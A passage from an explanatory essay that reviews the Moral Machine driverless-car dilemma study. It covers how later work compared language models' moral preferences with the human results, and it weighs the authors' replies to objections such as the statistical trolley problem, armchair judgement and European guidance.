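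Researchers outside the team have since used both levels of the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* kept only users with between 100 and 500 answers, which is enough to study individuals. But 100 answers is equivalent to nearly eight sessions, so these users are unusual even within an already unusual sample.

Much of the recent reuse compares language models with the human results. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on written dilemmas generated by the website's rules, using 10,000 for GPT-4 and 50,000 for each of the others, and estimated the nine AMCEs from the answers. The models broadly shared the human preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from the human pattern in places. Takemoto also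 found that the models tended to be more uncompromising than people.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. GPT-4's AMCEs for saving humans and for saving more lives were above 0.9, against about 0.6 for people. Three Claude models favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an AMCE of 0.4, while people slightly favoured pedestrians. Newer versions were not reliably closer to the human results. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who crossed legally (0.7), but later versions were almost neutral.

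The third study in the series covers 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured how far each model was from the human average:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's nine AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. The distance D was proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human average. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

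The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, and the larger models also differed in other ways, such as the computing power behind them. Takemoto also cannot rule out that the models' training data included material about the Moral Machine. Takemoto argues that the models could not have memorised the answers to so many generated dilemmas. This is a good argument about individual dilemmas, but a model could still have learned the published ranking of preferences from the many articles about it.

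### What the human baseline assumes

Using the Moral Machine results as a human baseline treats an average over millions of people as one person's view. The human AMCE of 0.49 for age would result if everyone saved the younger group about three times out of four, or if about three quarters of people always saved the younger group and the rest always saved the older one. In the second case nobody has a mild preference, yet a model that always agreed with the majority would look extreme. Takemoto's finding that models are more uncompromising than humans may therefore partly reflect disagreement among humans. The individual-level data could help distinguish these cases, at least for people who played many sessions.

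The comparison also assumes that written and illustrated dilemmas are equivalent. Models read a written dilemma, whereas most visitors saw only icons, and the effects among visitors were larger when they opened the written description. The public file records which visitors opened it, which would allow a closer comparison with the models.

Models had to choose between two outcomes, as visitors did. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in initial tests models often refused to answer the dilemmas because of their safety training. An experiment that discards or prevents refusals measures what a model chooses when it must answer, which may differ from what it would do if it could refuse.

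A single world average also hides differences between countries. Takemoto notes that most participants were from Western countries and that the results might differ if compared with another region's preferences. Some researchers have tried to account for these differences. Jin and colleagues translated 1,000 dilemmas into more than 100 languages and compared the models' answers with human preferences across cultures, according to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026). *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* used the country-level file instead of the world average.

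Finally, a model that moves closer to the human average has not necessarily improved. The human AMCE for social status is about 0.3, so a model that ignores status is as far from people on that attribute as one that favours executives twice as strongly as they do. The model that ignores status could move closer to humans by learning to sacrifice more homeless people, yet when the team asked visitors directly, the most common answer was that status should not matter.

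## What "Crowdsourcing moral machines" argues, and how its replies hold up

In March 2020, Awad and colleagues published "Crowdsourcing Moral Machines" in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They wanted these readers to take the ethics of driverless cars seriously and to accept polling as one way of studying it, though they never offered the average human answer as a target for machines. People kept asking engineers for their solution to the trolley problem, even engineers whose work had nothing to do with it, and few engineers had any training in such questions. Philosophers and lawyers had the training but rarely gave advice that a programmer could use. The team thought social scientists could help both groups by finding out what the public expects and expressing it in numbers.

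In a footnote, the team writes that the Moral Machine's answers are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of cars, because the site restricted what people could answer and real driving involves more complex choices about risk. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that using trolley cases to validate a machine's decisions misapplies philosophers' thought experiments. Given the footnote, that criticism does not apply to the team, but it is a stronger objection to researchers who score language models by their distance from the human average.

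Much of the article is a defence of polling against seven objections.

### Naive citizens

One objection is that members of the public may be biased or ill-informed, so perhaps experts should settle these questions alone. Awad and colleagues agree that experts should decide, and they reject a referendum. But experts who cannot agree might use public opinion as a tie-breaker, and those who overrule the public should know what resistance to expect. Bonnefon was blunter at a conference in Toulouse, saying that a global democratic exercise "would be a terrible idea" but that governments need to know what people won't accept (quoted in VentureBeat, *Moral Machine is learning how we want self driving cars to kill*, 2019).

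In a book chapter, *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan give the team's main reason for listening to the public. Building on the social dilemma from the 2015 surveys, they argue that even a rule all ethicists endorse saves nobody if buyers opt out of the cars that follow it. A government therefore needs to know what people find acceptable, whether it wants to follow their views or change them.

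This is a good argument, but it gives buyers more weight than pedestrians. A government that worried only about people opting out of driverless cars would listen less to pedestrians, who might be hit by the cars but cannot refuse to share the street with them.

The philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, object that settling a moral disagreement is itself a moral problem. They propose democratic participation, which involves debate and mutual justification as well as a vote. Clicking a box on a website involves no debate or justification. The team can answer that it never treated the clicks as votes. But Lazar and Klein also point out that such a survey doesn't show why people prefer what they do, which matters even for the team's modest purpose. A minister who has to explain why cars will not favour children needs to know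 whether people want to protect children because they have longer to live, because they are helpless, or because they are less to blame for being in the road.

### Simple scenarios

Real accidents offer more than two options, and nobody knows the outcomes in advance. Awad and colleagues reply that a controlled experiment has to be simple so that researchers can change one feature and see its effect. A realistic crash would teach them little about any other crash. The team left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely because everyone would have taken it, though they add that safe driving and appropriate speed are critically important in the wider debate.

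That is a sound defence of the site as an experiment, but it doesn't supply the quantities a car would need. Lazar and Klein imagine a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the two lives count equally, the car should accept the risk to the child. It should accept the risk to the pensioner only if the child's life counts more than five times as much, since 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The AMCE of 0.49 for age can't show whether it does, because someone who values the child slightly more and someone who values the child ten times more would both click on the same drawing.

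The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, thinks the site's question is the wrong one, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Sparing a baby instead of an old person may look right in a single crash. As a rule for every car, Jaques argues, it would let children dart around a supermarket car park in safety while cars swerved into the elderly, who would lose access to public places. Sparing only those who cross legally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road. Thinking about the whole pattern also suggests other remedies, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines.

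The car park example is exaggerated. A rule for unavoidable crashes applies only when a car cannot stop, which should almost never happen at parking speed. But Jaques is right that the data leave something out, because visitors judged one crash at a time and never saw what thousands of such choices would do to old people as a group. The team's defence of simplicity doesn't answer this objection, because the simplification removed that information.

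### Improbable crashes and the statistical trolley problem

In a January 2017 blog post, *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked readers how often they had been forced to choose which group of people to drive into. He argued that because human drivers never face this choice, driverless cars won't either. He said the question would have no practical impact on any car in the foreseeable future and would lead to no practical regulation.

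Awad and colleagues concede that for such a dilemma to arise, the car must be going too fast near a crossing, its brakes must fail, it must have no other way to stop, and the pedestrians must stand still. But they reply that even one such crash could badly damage public trust. In their chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues note that the first death involving a car in self-driving mode, in 2016, drew more media attention than the roughly 15,000 accidents that human drivers had in the United States that day. This supports the idea that a single crash can attract a lot of publicity, but the car in that crash was not choosing between victims. People may react strongly to any death that a driverless car causes, whether or not the car faced a dilemma.

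Their better reply is the statistical trolley problem, the question of how a fleet of AVs should share small risks among road users over millions of miles. An AV in the middle lane might have a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. If it moves away from the truck, its passengers are a little safer and the cyclist is in a little more danger. Nobody dies in almost all such manoeuvres, but when every car running the same software repeats them, they change who appears in the accident statistics.

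Awad and colleagues give an example with invented numbers. Conventional cars kill 100 people, and two driving programs would each reduce this to 20:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Cyclists' share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 95% |

Both programs result in the same total number of deaths, so the rule "minimise deaths" is not enough to choose between them. Program A cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%. Program B cuts passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by 5%. Both groups are safer than before under either program, but if B replaced A, 14 fewer passengers and 14 more cyclists would die.

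Many regulators have already banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because the bars disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether regulators should treat software the same way if it shifts risk from one group to another.

The example answers Brooks's argument from experience. One driver makes too few close passes to notice a pattern, but a manufacturer can find it in a whole fleet's records. Brooks was also wrong to expect no rules, since the German ethics commission proposed some the same year.

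It does less to justify the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues say that data on all-or-nothing dilemmas do not solve the statistical problem but are a useful starting point for studying it. The data are barely a starting point for this example, because none of the site's 20 characters was a cyclist, and the nearest comparison, between passengers and pedestrians, produced one of the weakest of the nine preferences. Visitors also were not told who was already dying on the roads, and Program B looks unfair because of that information.

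### Armchair judgement

Some critics would rather put people in a driving simulator, because what people say they would do often differs from what they do. Awad and colleagues accept that a simulator would better reveal how people act, but they consider the behaviour of human drivers irrelevant. Programmers decide in advance, so they can make a car do what people would want instead of copying a frightened driver's split-second reactions. The team wanted to know what people, "from the comfort of an armchair", believe is the best course of action.

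That answers the point about the simulator, but the team must then show that visitors gave considered judgements. The site was built to be quick and did little to encourage them. Lazar and Klein say that clicks on an online quiz are a great way to find out what people think before they engage their judgement, and that ethical machines should follow our best judgements, "not necessarily our first ones".

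The sliders that some visitors set after a session partly test the quick answers. They differed clearly from the clicks only on status, so the clicks seem to be a fair guide to people's strongest preferences, but not to their views on status. But setting a slider is also quick. Awad and colleagues cite work by Sütfeld and colleagues that suggests the results hold when researchers present the dilemmas in other ways, but changing the display doesn't give people more time to think. A stronger test would let people argue about the dilemmas and then answer again.

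The armchair reply also fits badly with the team's other reason for polling, which is to predict what people will refuse to accept. How people act matters a great deal for that prediction. Someone may approve of a rule from an armchair and still not buy the car, or object to the rule in a survey and buy the car anyway because it is cheap.

### Timing and distraction

The objection that it is too early to regulate draws on the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can shape a technology early in its life but cannot yet predict its effects, and by the time they understand those effects, the technology is hard to change. Awad and colleagues accept that it may be too early for rules but think now is the right time to collect preferences, which can take years.

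Driverless taxis have made part of this debate out of date. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, note that Waymo was running a fully autonomous service in San Francisco by 2024. They use the Moral Machine as an example of "science fiction science", their term for experiments on how people will respond to technology that does not exist yet. They also acknowledge that participants in such experiments may be unable to imagine how they would think and feel in an unfamiliar future. Bonnefon made a similar point about surveys on driverless cars in the 2025 interview with Politique Internationale, saying that people lack the benchmarks to judge accurately. Collecting opinions early was reasonable, but the answers from 2016 to 2018 came from people who had mostly never seen a driverless car. A new poll in cities that now have them would be a better guide.

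Another complaint is that dilemmas distract car makers from improving safety. Awad and colleagues call this "absolutely true" and conclude that social scientists should do the polling instead. They also find it highly implausible that the industry would sacrifice safety to pay for philosophy. In their chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues guess that ethics takes up a tiny fraction of what companies spend on engineering, though they admit they have no access to the companies' accounts.

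This reply deals with money but not with attention. The same chapter acknowledges that trolley problems threatened to crowd out more central questions about AVs, such as overall safety and environmental efficiency. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that many design choices in how these vehicles learn are far more morally important than trolley problems. A website that reached millions of people must have added to the imbalance, even if it cost the car industry nothing. Bonnefon seems to have become more sympathetic to this complaint. He told *Politique Internationale* that nobody can build the industry's future by studying the rarest accidents for years.

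### Do the dilemmas frighten people?

The project is meant to build trust in driverless cars, but its dilemmas could frighten people away from the cars and destroy that trust. Awad and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and cite two tests that Bonnefon and colleagues report in the opt-out chapter. Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 400 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and 369 finished the survey.

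To test for a causal effect, they randomly assigned people to read three AV dilemmas before or after answering four questions about driverless cars. The main analysis covers the 264 people who had never heard of such dilemmas, 132 in each group. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each group's average on a seven-point scale, where higher is more favourable. The last column shows how many times more strongly the data support "no effect" than "some effect".

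| Attitude | Dilemmas first | Questions first | Support for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AVs | 3.4–4.2 | 3.9–4.5 | 2.2 |
| Would choose one | 2.7–3.3 | 2.8–3.4 | 6.7 |
| Expects them to be safe | 3.6–4.3 | 3.4–4.1 | 7.4 |
| Not afraid | 3.3–3.9 | 3.5–4.1 | 5.8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence is fairly reassuring on safety and purchase, but less so on excitement. People who read the dilemmas first scored about 0.4 points lower on excitement, and a ratio of 2.2 is weak support for no effect. The intervals suggest that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.1.

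For the correlational test, the researchers asked all 369 people how much they already knew about the dilemmas. Those who knew more were more positive about AVs, but they also liked technology more. After the researchers adjusted for this and for demographics, knowing more was associated with slightly greater confidence in the cars' safety, but had almost no association with excitement, fear or willingness to buy.

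Awad and colleagues are therefore right that they found no statistical evidence of harm. But three dilemmas in a short survey are little exposure compared with months of headlines about killer cars, and the team measured attitudes only once, in that same survey. Furey and Hill (2020) reach the opposite conclusion about the project itself in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. The survey cannot rule out their conclusion, because it did not test the website or the publicity around it.

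### Germany's rules and society in the loop

To show how experts might use the data, Awad and colleagues compare it with the German ethics commission's 2017 rules. The commission and the public agreed that a car should sacrifice animals to save people, but disagreed about age, which the commission had ruled out as a criterion.

In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the team suggest where public opinion might break a tie. The German commission endorsed general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The team sees these as contradictory opinions in one recommendation, but they may be compatible, because a manufacturer can lower everyone's risk in advance without letting the car pick a victim when a crash is imminent. If they are, the commission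 needed to explain its distinction more clearly, and a poll would not have helped.

Awad and colleagues also warn that people in different countries could react differently to the same rule. They take the five countries that the consultancy KPMG ranked as most ready for AVs and predict that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might "stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Their data don't support the prediction of anger. Every country favoured people who crossed legally, and the scale of the team's chart starts at an AMCE of 0.25, which means sparing them about 62% of the time. Americans, Swedes and Britons shared this preference but held it less strongly.

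The article ends with a scheme that Rahwan calls "society in the loop". In it, engineers explain what their machines can do. Philosophers, lawyers and social theorists propose how the machines should behave and look for hidden moral hazards. Behavioural scientists measure what the public expects, with tools such as the Moral Machine. Regulators monitor the cars on the road, publish the results, and use their powers to change manufacturers' incentives. Citizens can then compare what the cars do with what they wanted, and the process starts again.

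The scheme partly answers Jaques's objection, because regulators who monitor whole fleets would notice if one group suffered more than its share of the harm. It doesn't settle how much weight regulators should give public opinion when it conflicts with expert advice. It also gives citizens little to do beyond answering surveys and reacting to results, which is less participation than Lazar and Klein want. Awad and colleagues describe it as a model, not an actual regulatory system.

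### Guidance since 2020

In March 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that Germany was the only country with any guidelines for AVs. Six months later, the European Commission published advice from an independent group of 14 experts chaired by Bonnefon. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) makes 20 recommendations, none of which would have cars rank people by age, sex or status.

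The experts treat a dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. They doubt that it is ethical or legal to let a car actively decide to hit a particular person, and they say it is hard to tell exactly when normal driving becomes a dilemma. By default, they would accept what a car does in a dilemma if it had followed their principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and could not reasonably have avoided the situation.

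One of those principles says that new cars should not put any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does. Programs A and B would both meet it. Another says that cars should reduce strong disparities in harm relative to the time each group spends on the road. Program B would almost certainly violate this one, because cyclists suffer 95% of the deaths, which would be proportionate only if they made up about 95% of road use. Program A might also need adjusting if cyclists make up much less than a quarter of road use.

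The group also suggests a way to protect children without valuing their lives more highly than other people's. Cars might slow down and leave more room around young children because their movements are harder to predict, as long as this doesn't raise the harm to anyone else above its current level. The group also recommends involving the public through "inclusive deliberation" about how to handle dilemmas, which is closer to what Lazar and Klein proposed than to a quiz like the Moral Machine.

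Bonnefon's work for the Commission is consistent with the team's statements that the data should inform experts and not bind them. Rahwan and colleagues say that the Moral Machine contributed to a public debate that informs policy, and that studies of this kind have shaped recommendations and later legislation. They also admit that such influence is hard to assess, because companies and sometimes policymakers do not reveal how they use behavioural research.

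Bonnefon still defends the basic approach. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, published in the journal *Cognition* in 2025, he argues that lists of ethical principles are often not enough, because machines need quantitative guidance when principles conflict, and that researchers must find out what people want in such situations. For the statistical trolley problem, they would have to ask how many extra passenger deaths people would accept to prevent one cyclist's death. The Moral Machine did not include a question of that kind.
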